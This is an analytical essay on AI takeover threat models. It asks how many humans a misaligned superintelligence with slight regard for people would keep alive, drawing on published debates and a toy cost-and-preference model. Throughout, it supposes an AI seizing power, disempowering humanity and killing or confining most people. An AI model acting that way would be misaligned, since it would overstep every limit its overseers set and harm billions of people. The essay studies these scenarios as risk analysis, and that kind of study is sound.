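# How many humans a superintelligence that cared slightly about them would keep alive

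## The argument that a superintelligence would keep only some humans

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than all of humanity, whose aims differ from what its makers intended. No such system exists. People who write about the risk usually start from a hypothetical takeover, in which misaligned AI gains effectively all power and humans can no longer change the outcome. They disagree about how likely a takeover is and about what would happen to the eight billion people on Earth afterward.

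A superintelligence could kill everyone without malice, as a side effect of industrial expansion. If its control were uncontested, it would have uses for factories, power plants and spacecraft, and could build them far faster than any human economy has grown. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists some of the ways this could make Earth unlivable: waste heat from infrastructure that covers the surface, the capture of all the Sun's energy, and the dismantling of planets for raw materials. People in remote places might survive a war or a plague, but they would be very unlikely to survive changes like these.

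The opposing argument is that a superintelligence would need only a very weak reason to keep humans alive. An expanding civilisation could eventually use the matter and energy of many galaxies (its reachable resources), and keeping humans alive would take a negligible share of them, usually guessed to be well under a billionth. Slight regard here means any reason that leads the AI to use a very small part of its resources to keep humans, such as a faint concern for people, a wish to study them or the hope of selling them to somebody. A mind with messy preferences could easily have such a reason, and then humanity would survive.

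A superintelligence that cared slightly about humans might keep only some of them alive. If keeping a few thousand alive satisfied that concern, it would have no reason to keep eight billion. Almost everything written on this is conjecture by a small circle of people, much of it in comment threads, and the probabilities they give are guesses, as most of them say.

### What "humanity survives" can mean

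Everyone alive at the takeover might live on. Or a few people might be kept alive in a reserve, a sealed habitat, or something like a zoo, while everybody else dies. Or there might be no living humans, only records of them in the form of genomes, writings, and uploads. An upload is a copy of a person's mind, taken from the brain and either run or just stored on a computer. "Humanity survives" is true whether eight billion people live or six thousand do, and some people would say it even if only stored uploads remained.

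In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks three outcomes by how much the AI would have to give up. It would give up the most by leaving Earth habitable, less by keeping people physically alive somewhere, and the least by keeping them only as uploads. He points out that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. He does not say how many people the shelter would hold, which would depend on how large someone chose to make it.

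Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a takeover to kill us, has granted that some people might survive in some form. In the comments on his *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo, or on a spare asteroid turned into a computer. He also found it plausible that the AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. These possibilities mattered little to him compared with the loss of the wider universe. Another participant objected that most people care a lot more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. That seems right, and it is why the number of survivors matters. If five thousand people survived, a person chosen at random would have about a one in 1.6 million chance of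 being among them.

### Where the definitions draw the line

Published estimates rarely treat the case where only a few humans survive separately, because each definition of extinction counts it as either extinction or survival.

Greenblatt counts extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If four thousand people survived in a shelter, that would not be extinction. Under his definition, people who agree to become uploads have not died, but people the AI scans without consent have, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. To keep readers from misreading his 25% chance of extinction, he also gives the expected share of people now alive who die, which he puts at around half. But an expected share is an average, so his estimate that about 35% of people die in worlds without extinction could describe many worlds that each lose a third of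 their people, or a mixture of worlds where hardly anyone dies and worlds where nearly everyone does.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a different threshold for extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 forecasters debate global risks for several months and estimate their probabilities. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000." By this definition, a disaster that left only the four thousand people in their shelter alive would count as extinction. If six thousand survived, it would count as a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. So would a disaster that killed one person in nine and left seven billion alive.

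The forecasters also pictured survivors as people the AI failed to reach or did not bother to reach. In the team summaries that Hadshar collects, the arguments against expecting extinction are that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, and that millions of people live so remotely that an AI would have little incentive to hunt them down. We can therefore learn little from the tournament's figures about how many people an AI would choose to keep alive.

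The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a wider range of outcomes. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the people concerned about AI 40%, to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which could mean a major decline in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. Readers can't tell from these combined figures how likely either group thought a world with ten thousand people was.

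A commenter under Soares's post roughly estimated a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-six chance that some people would survive, but fewer than eighty million, which is close to the case of an AI keeping only some humans alive. The commenter later lowered the 50% estimate to perhaps 20%.

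### From everyone to "some humans"

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the clearest shift from all of humanity to part of it in a forum comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the very distant future. MacAskill had written that the human species continues in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, and a reader asked him to say more.

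He started with everybody, saying that all of current civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. He added that the human species could live on a tiny fraction of that. A few lines later, he wrote that the AI needs a motive "to keep some humans around", and he concluded that any tiny motivation is enough.

MacAskill was asking whether the species would continue, and a few thousand people who have children are enough for that, so this isn't a mistake for his purpose. But his aside is a problem for anyone using the same argument to show that the rest of us would live. If the species can survive on a tiny fraction of what civilisation uses, an AI whose motive is to keep the species can do so with fewer resources than it would need to keep everyone.

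His list of possible motives includes intrinsic concern, nostalgia, commitments the AI made to win some humans over, scientific experiments, and the thought that humans might be running the AI in a simulation. It also includes acausal trade, a supposed bargain between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return. Any of these might lead an AI to keep some humans, but how many would depend on the motive. For example, a commitment would give the AI a reason to keep the people it was made to, while an experiment would require only enough subjects for its design.

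### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case for a small spared population is short:

1. After takeover the AI chooses how many humans to keep, and each further person costs it something, however little.
2. A small number of humans satisfies, or nearly satisfies, its reason for keeping any.
3. Nothing else gives it a reason to keep the rest.

So it keeps few.

Suppose the AI has already provided for five thousand people. Keeping one more alive would use a tiny amount of matter and energy and, by premise 2, would add nothing or almost nothing that the AI wants. If it adds nothing, the AI stops there, even if another person would use only a billionth of a billionth of its resources. If it adds almost nothing, the AI has to weigh a tiny gain against a tiny loss, and could decide either way.

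The argument that keeping humans alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources explains why it might give up that much for us. It doesn't bear on Premise 2, which concerns what the AI wants and how much of it is enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, made a closely related point in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responding to people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. He observes that the billionaire Bernard Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he has $170 billion. Arnault could send it, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Quantity also depends on what someone wants, so a rich man who wants a pair of peacocks on his lawn does not buy ten thousand of them just because he can afford to.

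Premise 2 is false of some kinds of regard, however. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the main defender of the cheapness argument, has one of these in mind. In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he says that humans care a little about "the actual cows getting what they actually want", as distinct from liking how cows look. An AI with that attitude to humans would care about each existing person, so keeping a sample would not satisfy it. Christiano's version of the argument, if it works at all, therefore supports keeping far more people than MacAskill's does, although people tend to use the same name for both.

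The other premises are also open to doubt. Premise 1 looks the safest, but Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of keeping people alive is a short delay to industrial expansion, and a delay that keeps Earth livable for one town may well keep it livable for everybody. Premise 3 has to hold for every AI with a share of the power. If one of them cared about each living person and had the resources to keep them all alive, the indifference of the rest might not matter.

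The argument also assumes that the AI cares slightly about humans, that it acts on this small priority (Greenblatt thinks a failure to do so is plausible but unlikely), and that enough people survive the takeover for the AI to have a choice about how many to keep.

### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The question of how many humans would survive arose from a dispute over whether any would. In a 2023 post, Soares argued that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would consume the biosphere and the Sun because it had uses for both. He added that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be easier than watching them. This second argument is relevant to how many humans an AI would keep, since eight billion free people are more likely to build a rival than a few thousand under guard. One commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent police to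 every human would still take a trivial amount of resources.

Soares also noted that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that the remaining horses survive because some humans enjoy having them around. He meant this as a reason to make AI care about us. It is also an example of a population shrinking towards the size its keepers wanted, and the argument here is that the same would happen to humans kept by a superintelligence.

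Christiano's reply gave the version that later writers use of the argument that sparing humans would take few resources. He asked for numbers and guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against humans would outweigh that gain. He noted that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on all sorts of causes, even the good treatment of fictional characters. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he expected such an AI to build an optimised facsimile of us, which he counted as killing us.

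Yudkowsky's position was similar. According to the transcript of a question session for the podcast Bankless, he agreed that an AI would need to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. He objected that producing a tiny amount of care is as hard as producing complete care, much as a computer that ran Windows 11 only occasionally would still need all of Windows 11 written for it. His 2024 essay drew more comments. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a September 2024 post, reviewed the exchange and said that something in it still felt unresolved.

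In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of its online supplement, they argue that one small preference among millions would come out distorted by the others. They think an AI that liked preserving humans would probably want to edit them first, and they consider even "some happy humans in a terrarium" a narrow and unlikely outcome. Greenblatt, in notes from the same year, calls it implausible that everyone's death is overwhelmingly likely. The terrarium is much the same idea as the shelter, and neither side asks how big it would be.

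In comments in May 2026, MacAskill estimated that if humans are disempowered, the chance that the species continues past 2100 is above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. A commenter named Linch mostly agreed, but thought the mechanics of a takeover made a death toll under 5% or over 95% of people more plausible than one around 35%. Either outcome is compatible with MacAskill's estimate. A 95% loss would still leave 400 million people, about 100,000 times the few thousand who might be enough to continue the species.

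## What it would cost to keep everyone, and to keep each further person

Nearly every published estimate of what it would cost an AI to spare humanity covers everyone at once, or the whole Earth. Few writers discuss how the cost changes with the number of people, which is the subject of Premise 1, that each further person costs the AI something. Any per-person figure has to come from dividing up the published estimates, which are guesses, so it can be no better than they are.

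### What the estimates measure

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with collectors, a structure known as a Dyson shell, and take all of its light. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the cost of leaving a hole in the shell for Earth. Our planet has a radius of about 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light. Other writers have estimated different things:

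| Estimate | What the AI keeps | Cost | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Sunlight for the whole Earth | 4.5 in ten billion | The Sun's output |
| MacAskill | Present civilisation | 1 in ten trillion | The solar system's resources |
| Christiano | Humanity | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | Everything the AI could get |
| Greenblatt | Humans, physically alive | Well under 1 in a billion | Reachable resources |
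| Greenblatt | Uploads only | About 1 in a trillion | Reachable resources |

MacAskill didn't explain how he got his figure, but it is about right if it refers to energy. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts humanity's current power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts, so our use equals about one part in 33 trillion of that output. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries thousands of times more power than we use. Yudkowsky also gives a much lower figure, which counts only the power human bodies use. Each body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts. This leaves out growing food and everything else people need.

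These are all shares of a single star. Ord estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could still affect between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. An AI could give humanity the entire Sun, forever, and lose at most a billionth of a trillionth of the total. Christiano and Greenblatt give much larger figures because they count lost time.

### Why delay is the main cost

To keep people alive, the AI would have to hold back its industrial expansion until they were somewhere safe, or for as long as it wanted Earth to stay habitable. Greenblatt guesses keeping people physically alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. Christiano's guess was also closer to a month than a year. He thought people who expect AI to advance much more suddenly than he does should expect a delay of hours or days.

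The longer we wait, the fewer galaxies we can reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Distant galaxies keep passing the point beyond which nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, could ever reach them. Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that we lose about three of them every year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume. A month's delay therefore loses one part in 60 billion, which is roughly a quarter of a galaxy, or somewhere between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars.

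So Greenblatt's "well under a billionth" holds up, since losing a billionth would take a five-year delay. Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to a delay of about two days to five years. The proportion lost hardly depends on the speed of the AI's spacecraft. Ord finds similar percentages for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, although slower craft reach far fewer galaxies. His figures assume that the standard cosmological model is correct. If the expansion of space is not accelerating, the loss from waiting would need recalculating.

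### Fixed cost and cost per head

Suppose the AI keeps N people. Its cost is then

cost(N) = F + D(N) + uN

where F is what it pays for keeping anyone at all, D(N) is the cost of the delay while it gets N people to safety, and u is the upkeep of one person.

Upkeep is the easiest cost to estimate, and it matters least. At 1,500 watts each, supporting all eight billion people would take 12 trillion watts, a minute part of one star's output, while a month's delay loses at least 17 billion stars. Guarding people needn't add much to this, even with several superintelligent police for every human. If the AI only had to guard the outside of one habitat, most of the cost of guarding would belong in the fixed cost, F.

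Upkeep would be a heavier burden early on. While the AI's industry was still small, giving power to humans would leave less for building more industry, which would slow all later growth. If the AI had only as much power as humanity uses now, supporting everyone at today's standard would take all of it. But Earth would still be livable at that stage, and people could mostly feed themselves.

That leaves the delay, which might depend heavily on the number of people or hardly at all. If moving everyone into shelters takes a month, and the time is proportional to the number of people, the AI loses between two and two hundred stars for each person it moves. Moving five thousand people would take 1.6 seconds. No actual evacuation could be that quick, but on this assumption the AI would lose less than a millionth as many stars by moving that small group as by moving everyone.

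However, an AI with enough vehicles could collect everyone at the same time. The delay would then depend on the slowest journey, so collecting five thousand people from all over the world could take as long as collecting eight billion. The AI would save time by leaving out whoever was hardest to reach. It might abandon some herders on the Mongolian steppe and keep everyone in Shanghai, which would still leave far more than a few thousand people alive.

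The delay could also be close to zero however many people the AI kept. Replying to comments on his notes, Greenblatt suggested that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. The AI would lose time only if the move continued past the date when Earth would otherwise have become unlivable. A few thousand people would almost certainly be indoors by then. Eight billion might be as well, because an industry that can ruin a planet is very large. For its waste heat to equal even 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would have to use about 170 times as much power as humanity does today. Running shelters for everyone at today's consumption would take about 0.6% of that. Moving everyone in time is less likely if something other than waste heat ruins Earth first. Christiano thinks climate damage from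 the byproducts of rapid industrialisation matters much more than a Dyson shell does, and a smaller industry might be enough to cause that damage.

For an AI with that much machinery, it seems the better guess that the resources needed to keep humans alive would depend little on how many there are. If so, an AI that keeps anyone can keep everyone with almost no extra resources. Going from five thousand people to eight billion would add only their upkeep, and an AI that got any noticeable benefit from each additional person would probably keep them all.

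### Earth, shelters and uploads

How much the number matters also depends on how the AI chooses to keep humans alive. Preserving Earth would sacrifice the most resources of the three options in the Redwood Research notes, though Greenblatt still puts the loss at probably less than a billionth of reachable resources. A commenter doubted that sparing Earth would delay the AI's expansion only slightly, because an AI that began by taking Earth apart might get going much faster than one that had to start with the Moon and then Mercury. Greenblatt replied that the delay should be less than three years, and probably less than one. A three-year delay would lose about 0.6 billionths of reachable resources, which is consistent with his earlier estimate.

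Almost none of what the AI gives up depends on how many people live on Earth, because holding back its industry to keep the planet habitable for five thousand people also keeps it habitable for the other eight billion. To end up with only five thousand, the AI would have to kill the rest or stop them from having children, which takes some effort. MacAskill makes the related point that deliberately killing everybody would be wasteful. So on a preserved Earth, keeping a further person could save the AI effort, and premise 1 would be false, unless free people are dangerous enough to be worth removing. A small danger would be enough, since a one-in-60-billion chance of losing everything to a human rebellion is as bad for a patient AI as a month's delay.

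In shelters, the number could matter more, since the AI has to build the space and move people into it.

Uploads would take even fewer resources, about a trillionth of those the AI could reach or possibly less. One commenter was surprised that Greenblatt thought living people would take at most a thousand times as much as uploads, since the AI could store uploads without ever running them, while living people need support for generation after generation. Greenblatt answered that the largest loss is the same in both cases and comes from the short delay while the AI rounds people up. After that, he thinks, supporting them would take almost no resources by comparison, even if the AI gave them a star of their own.

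An AI that would give up at most a trillionth of its reachable resources to keep humans could wait about 44 hours. That is too short to preserve Earth if Greenblatt's guess of a year or so is roughly right. By his figure for uploads, it is long enough to scan everyone, though whether an upload counts as survival is a separate question. How many people the AI could keep physically alive depends on what causes the delay. If moving everyone takes a month and the time is proportional to the number of people, 44 hours is enough for about 480 million of them. If the delay is a month however few people are moved, the AI would shelter nobody. If there is no delay, because the shelters are ready before Earth becomes unlivable, it could keep everyone. So an AI with this same slight regard for humans might keep almost any number of them alive, depending on facts about construction and transport that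 nobody knows.

An AI that would give up a billionth could wait five years. On Greenblatt's figures, it could afford to leave everyone on Earth.

### An AI that cannot wait

These sums are for a patient AI that values a galaxy as much in ten billion years as it does now. Greenblatt notes that a small motive may not be enough if the AI is effectively impatient, so that it counts a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. Even an AI that valued everything only 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose nearly 1% by waiting a month, which is about half a billion times the loss from galaxies passing out of reach in that month.

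In that case the AI might keep a small group but not everyone. If the delay is proportional to the number of people, the impatient AI would lose about five billionths of what it values by keeping five thousand people, and nearly a hundredth by keeping everyone. A very weak motive might outweigh the smaller loss but couldn't outweigh the larger one. If the delay is fixed, the AI would lose as much by keeping five thousand people as by keeping eight billion, and would probably keep none. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely, because much of what such an AI wanted would lose its value before the takeover was finished, and because the AI would be more inclined to accept a deal from humans.

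A race between AIs has a similar effect. Christiano pointed out that a couple of days makes little difference to the AIs' combined total, but that one that moved that much faster than the others could get a much larger share. An AI that paused would lose whatever its rivals took in the meantime, which could be most of what it hoped to have. It might still be able to bring a few thousand people along without slowing down. So the case for a small spared population is strongest when time is short and the delay grows with the number of people.

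Greenblatt thinks there is about a 20% chance that impatience, a race or a plain failure to act defeats a small motive.

### Whether a small cost is small enough

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault uses $77 because it is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of Arnault's fortune, the same fraction as Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

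One commenter objected that Arnault has given tens of millions to charity, so it would have been correct to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. Another thought humanity's request was easier to grant than a request for money, because we would only be asking to keep something we already have. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they barely weaken the argument, which was only that being able to spare something easily doesn't create a motive to do so. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep us could do it on 800 gigawatts, and says that the solar system wouldn't even need to be large in that case. His comparison with Arnault gives us no evidence about whether an AI would want to keep us.

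Arnault couldn't give $77 to everyone alive, because that would cost about $600 billion, which is more than he has. A commenter put his actual donations at around $100 million, or about one cent for each person on Earth, and he gave them to particular causes. But in the comparison with an AI, the $77 stands for the whole Earth and everybody on it, so, as another commenter pointed out, the AI would only need to spare one Earth.

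The reply to this was a speech in which an imaginary future AI asks why it should spare an Earth for humans when every earlier generation of AI would then want one too. If billions of other causes had an equally good claim, the AI couldn't satisfy them all, however little each one required. But the speech doesn't explain why the other claims would be as good as ours, and another commenter answered that humans are at least unusual in having made AI possible.

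A commenter on Greenblatt's notes made a different objection, that caring slightly about something does not imply spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Even if preserving Earth took only a billionth of all resources, the commenter argued, that could be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI could do a great deal with a galaxy. By Ord's count, a billionth would be more like twenty galaxies, and a single galaxy would cover a delay of only about four months. The commenter compared the AI to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

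Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant one strong enough for the AI to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, however much that turned out to be. He agreed that this would be a very large amount in absolute terms, and that there is another kind of caring, which the scale of the universe would outweigh. Estimates of the resources needed to keep people alive can't show which kind an AI would have, because that depends on its preferences.

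Whether the delay grows with the number of people matters even more to an AI that counts in whole stars and galaxies. If it does grow, the AI loses between ten thousand and a million stars by keeping five thousand people, and at least 17 billion by keeping everyone. If the delay is the same for five thousand people as for everyone, the AI loses its quarter of a galaxy just by keeping the first five thousand. Not keeping the rest of humanity would then save it about 12 trillion of the 4 × 10^26 watts that the Sun gives off.

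## Whether a weak preference grows with the number of people kept

Two AIs could both be willing to give up a billionth of their resources for humans and still keep very different numbers of people alive. An AI that cared as much about the eight-billionth person as the first might keep everybody, while one that cared less about each additional person might keep a few thousand.

### A model of the choice

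The following model is only an illustration. It uses made-up numbers for what the AI wants, and none of the writers discussed here has proposed it.

The AI chooses how many people to keep, N, anywhere from zero to eight billion, so as to make this as large as possible:

V(N) − F − cN

V(N) is what keeping N people is worth to the AI, as a share of its reachable resources. F is again the fixed amount the AI gives up if it keeps anyone at all, and c is the amount it gives up for each additional person, including upkeep and any delay that person adds.

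Suppose that, leaving F aside, keeping everyone alive would take a billionth of the AI's resources, which is near the top of the published guesses. Then c is a billionth divided by eight billion, or 1.25 × 10^-19. The AI does best to keep adding people as long as the next one is worth more to it than c.

Under per-person concern, each individual has the same weight, v, so V(N) = vN. If v is larger than c, every further person is a gain and the AI keeps all eight billion. That condition holds when all of humanity together is worth more to the AI than a billionth of its resources. If v is smaller than c, it keeps nobody. No value of v leads it to prefer keeping only a few thousand people, though if v equals c exactly, it doesn't care how many it keeps.

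A saturating preference levels off. One formula with this shape is

V(N) = K(1 − e^(−N/s))

where K is the most that any number of people could be worth to the AI, and s determines how quickly it gets there. Let K be a millionth and s be 10,000. The first 10,000 people then provide 63% of everything the AI could want from humans, and the first 50,000 provide over 99%. It stops adding people when the value of the next one has fallen to c, which happens at

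N = s × ln(K / (s × c))

With these numbers, K / (s × c) is 800 million, its natural logarithm is about 20.5, and the AI keeps about 205,000 people, or one in 39,000 of us. This result is odd because the AI cares quite a lot by the standards of the debate. It would give up a thousand times the resources needed to keep everyone if that were the only way to have humans at all. But it lets the rest die to save a billionth of its resources, because 205,000 people already provide all but one part in 800 million of what it could get from us.

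With a logarithmic preference, each person adds less than the one before, but the total never levels off:

V(N) = a × ln(1 + N)

Each doubling of the number of people adds roughly the same value, so going from four million people to eight million is worth as much to the AI as going from four thousand to eight thousand. The best number to keep is about a/c, so the AI adds people until their combined cost reaches about a, whatever each person costs. It keeps eight million people if a is a trillionth, and everyone if a is a billionth, which is the cost of keeping everyone.

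The AI might instead have a rule against killing people. Then it would keep everyone regardless of the costs and benefits, including the fixed cost. But if the rule covered only deliberate killing, the AI could still boil the oceans for some other purpose and kill people as a side effect. If it covered every death the AI caused, the AI could still stop people from having children, and eight billion people could dwindle to none in about a century. A rule that the AI would break for a large enough gain is the same as per-person concern with a very large v.

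### How much the cost per person matters

The table shows how many people three of these AIs would keep, depending on the resources each person requires, with no fixed overhead. The AI with per-person concern values all of humanity at a hundred-millionth of its resources. The other two are the same as before, with *a* set to a trillionth.

| Cost of keeping everyone, as a share of what the AI could have | Per-person concern | Saturating preference | Logarithmic preference |
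|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nobody | 44,000 | Nobody |
| 1 in a million | Nobody | 136,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Everyone | 205,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in a trillion | Everyone | 274,000 | Everyone |
| 3 in 10^35 | Everyone | 790,000 | Everyone |

The top row is roughly what the impatient AI would lose from a month's delay. The bottom row counts only the power that eight billion people use today, and assumes that at least 10^21 stars are within reach. That row applies if the delay doesn't depend on how many people the AI keeps.

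The argument that an AI would spare us because we need so few resources holds for two of these columns. With per-person concern, the AI keeps everyone if each person needs few enough resources, and otherwise keeps nobody. With a logarithmic preference, if each person needs a thousandth of the resources, the AI keeps a thousand times as many people, up to the whole population.

With a saturating preference, cutting the resources needed to keep each person alive by a factor of a thousand adds about 69,000 survivors. The number of survivors depends on the logarithm of the resources needed per person, so it rises only eighteenfold from the top row of the table to the bottom, even though those resources fall by more than thirty powers of ten. For the AI to keep all eight billion people, the resources needed per person would have to fall by a factor with about 347,000 digits. Needing few resources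 per person is a good reason to expect that such an AI would keep somebody, but it has little effect on how many.

How much the AI cares makes little difference either. If K were a trillionth instead of a millionth, the AI would still keep 67,000 people. The result depends much more on s, the number of people it takes to make a good start on satisfying the AI. If s is 1,000, the AI keeps about 23,000 people; if it is a million, about 16 million; if it is a billion, everyone. The 205,000 is only an invented s of 10,000 multiplied by about 20. Nobody knows what s would be for a real AI, or whether any preference it had would follow a formula like this one.

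Even an AI with a saturating preference would keep everyone if keeping each further person took no resources, or saved some, because each person still adds a minute amount of value. This could happen on a preserved Earth, and also with shelters if they took as few resources as in the bottom row. By keeping 790,000 people instead of eight billion, the AI would save about three parts in 10^35 of its resources, and it loses about 200 quadrillion times that much by waiting for one second. If choosing who would live delayed it even for a moment, it would do better to keep everyone. But it might not have to choose, because it could stop building when it had enough room for the number of people it wanted.

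### How a fixed cost can turn a few people into none

F affects whether keeping people is worth it to the AI at all, but not the best number to keep if it does.

The AI with a logarithmic preference that keeps eight million people gains the equivalent of about 15 trillionths of its resources from having them, after subtracting the resources they use. A month's delay would lose it about 17 trillionths, so it would keep nobody if sheltering any number of people required a month's wait. If it cared an eighth more, it would wait and keep nine million. So with a fixed delay of a month, an AI of this kind never keeps just a few thousand people, because any that cares enough to wait also wants to keep millions.

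A saturating preference can still lead the AI to keep only a small number of people. Suppose K is ten trillionths. The AI would keep about 90,000 people if doing so caused no delay, but with a month's delay it would lose more than those people are worth to it, so it would keep none. If K were twenty trillionths, it would keep about 97,000 despite the same delay.

The fixed cost could also be the effort of arranging something, rather than a delay. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research call such costs transaction costs, and they can matter even when the thing arranged takes few resources. He thinks they are one reason why people and organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, though he adds that AIs in the middle of a massive industrial expansion might be better placed to do so. Shelters for a few thousand people would need much the same attention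 at the start as shelters for millions, so this cost would be mostly fixed. It makes a superintelligence more likely to keep nobody alive rather than a few people, but does little to make it more likely to keep a few rather than everyone.

### An AI with more than one reason

Each AI considered so far has had one simple preference. An AI with messy preferences might well have several, which is a serious problem for the prediction that it would spare only a small population.

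Suppose the AI that wants some humans around, and keeps 205,000 of them, also cares a little about each person. As soon as v is larger than c, every further person is worth keeping for their own sake, and the AI keeps all eight billion. Its concern for individuals, added up over all of humanity, only has to be worth just over a billionth of its resources, or about a thousandth of the value it places on having some humans around. If keeping a further person uses only the resources for their upkeep, practically any concern for individuals is enough.

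For the AI to keep only some of us, it must have a reason to keep humans but practically no concern for each of them. This is possible, just as a collector might want a few specimens of a beetle and feel nothing for any particular beetle. But it is a narrower condition than "the AI cares slightly", and the more miscellaneous small preferences an AI has, the more likely it seems that at least one would be about individuals.

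Extra preferences could also reduce the number of people the AI keeps. It might want to use the space for something else, in which case c is higher than materials and delay alone would make it. Or it might slightly dislike large numbers of humans.

### Christiano's kindness

In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano used the word "kindness" for respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want, and thought that humans collectively would use far more than a millionth. His reason for expecting a trillionth from an AI was that minds have a great many separate preferences, and nothing in how they develop pushes very hard against a kindness that small.

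Each of us is a weak agent who exists and would rather not die, so kindness in this sense is a per-person concern and ought to grow with the number of people. But some of what Christiano said is closer to a rule. He wrote that we kill cows because it helps us to achieve something else that we want, and that we wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily insignificant reason. An AI with that attitude wouldn't let eight billion people die to save a billionth of its resources, unless it considered a billionth significant.

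Per-person concern leads an AI to keep everyone or nobody only if it can move as many resources as it likes from its other projects. It couldn't do this if it had a fixed share of resources for weak agents, which is how Christiano measures kindness. He suggested that a mind might be like an economy of smaller agents, some fraction of them kind, and then the kind ones could use only the resources they had. If they had a trillionth of the total and keeping everyone alive took a billionth, they could keep eight million people. The rest would die, although the kind agents, unlike an AI with a saturating preference, would want to keep them too.

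Christiano seems to have known that the size of the budget mattered. When Soares raised the possibility that an AI would store people's brain-states and run them later, Christiano agreed that this was an important distinction with a budget of a trillionth, but said that with a billionth he didn't think humans would have to die at all.

A fixed budget would also have to cover any other weak agents the AI cared about. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out that an AI might care no more about humans than about whales or chimpanzees, and that protecting most humans would then seem to require far more resources overall. The commenter also worried that it would be hard to separate one species from the ecosystems it depends on. Greenblatt accepted the point but thought it natural for an AI to care more about the preferences of humans. Without a fixed budget, keeping whales wouldn't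 increase the resources needed to keep each person, so the objection is weaker for an AI that decides about each individual separately.

### A penalty for each person killed

A comment on the Redwood Research version of the notes gives the clearest numerical example of per-person concern. The commenter imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. It would lose eight billion units by killing everyone, which the commenter describes as much more than the solar system is worth to the AI, but much less than everything it could reach. So the AI would slow its expansion a little to avoid killing us, but would give us only what we needed to stay alive and plausibly be happy.

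The numbers don't quite support this. Eight billion units is the value of eight million stars. With 10^21 to 10^23 stars within reach, the AI loses between about 6,000 and 600,000 of them for every second it waits, so it would wait 21 minutes at most, and perhaps only 13 seconds. If keeping people alive took a month, it would kill everyone, and the penalty for each death would have to be at least 2,000 units to prevent that. If keeping people alive caused no delay, it would keep everyone even with a penalty far smaller than one unit. The reader no doubt chose round numbers just to illustrate this kind of preference, and they do that well, since in each case the AI keeps either everyone or nobody.

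The example counts deaths, and the result would be very different if the AI instead gained one unit for every living human. A single star gives off enough power for more than 200 billion trillion people at today's consumption, so using a star to support humans would be worth vastly more to the AI than the 1,000 units it could get by using the star for itself. The AI would then fill the reachable universe with people, which is far more than slight regard. Per-person concern stays slight only if it is about people who already exist, or about not killing anyone.

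The reader gave about a 1% chance that an AI would be like this. On this view, getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require so much of alignment to go right that there probably wouldn't have been a takeover.

### Wanting humanity to continue

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe's resources if AIs value our welfare at least slightly. Its analogy is that we would probably protect a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from extinction or mistreatment if doing so took trivial resources and carried no risk.

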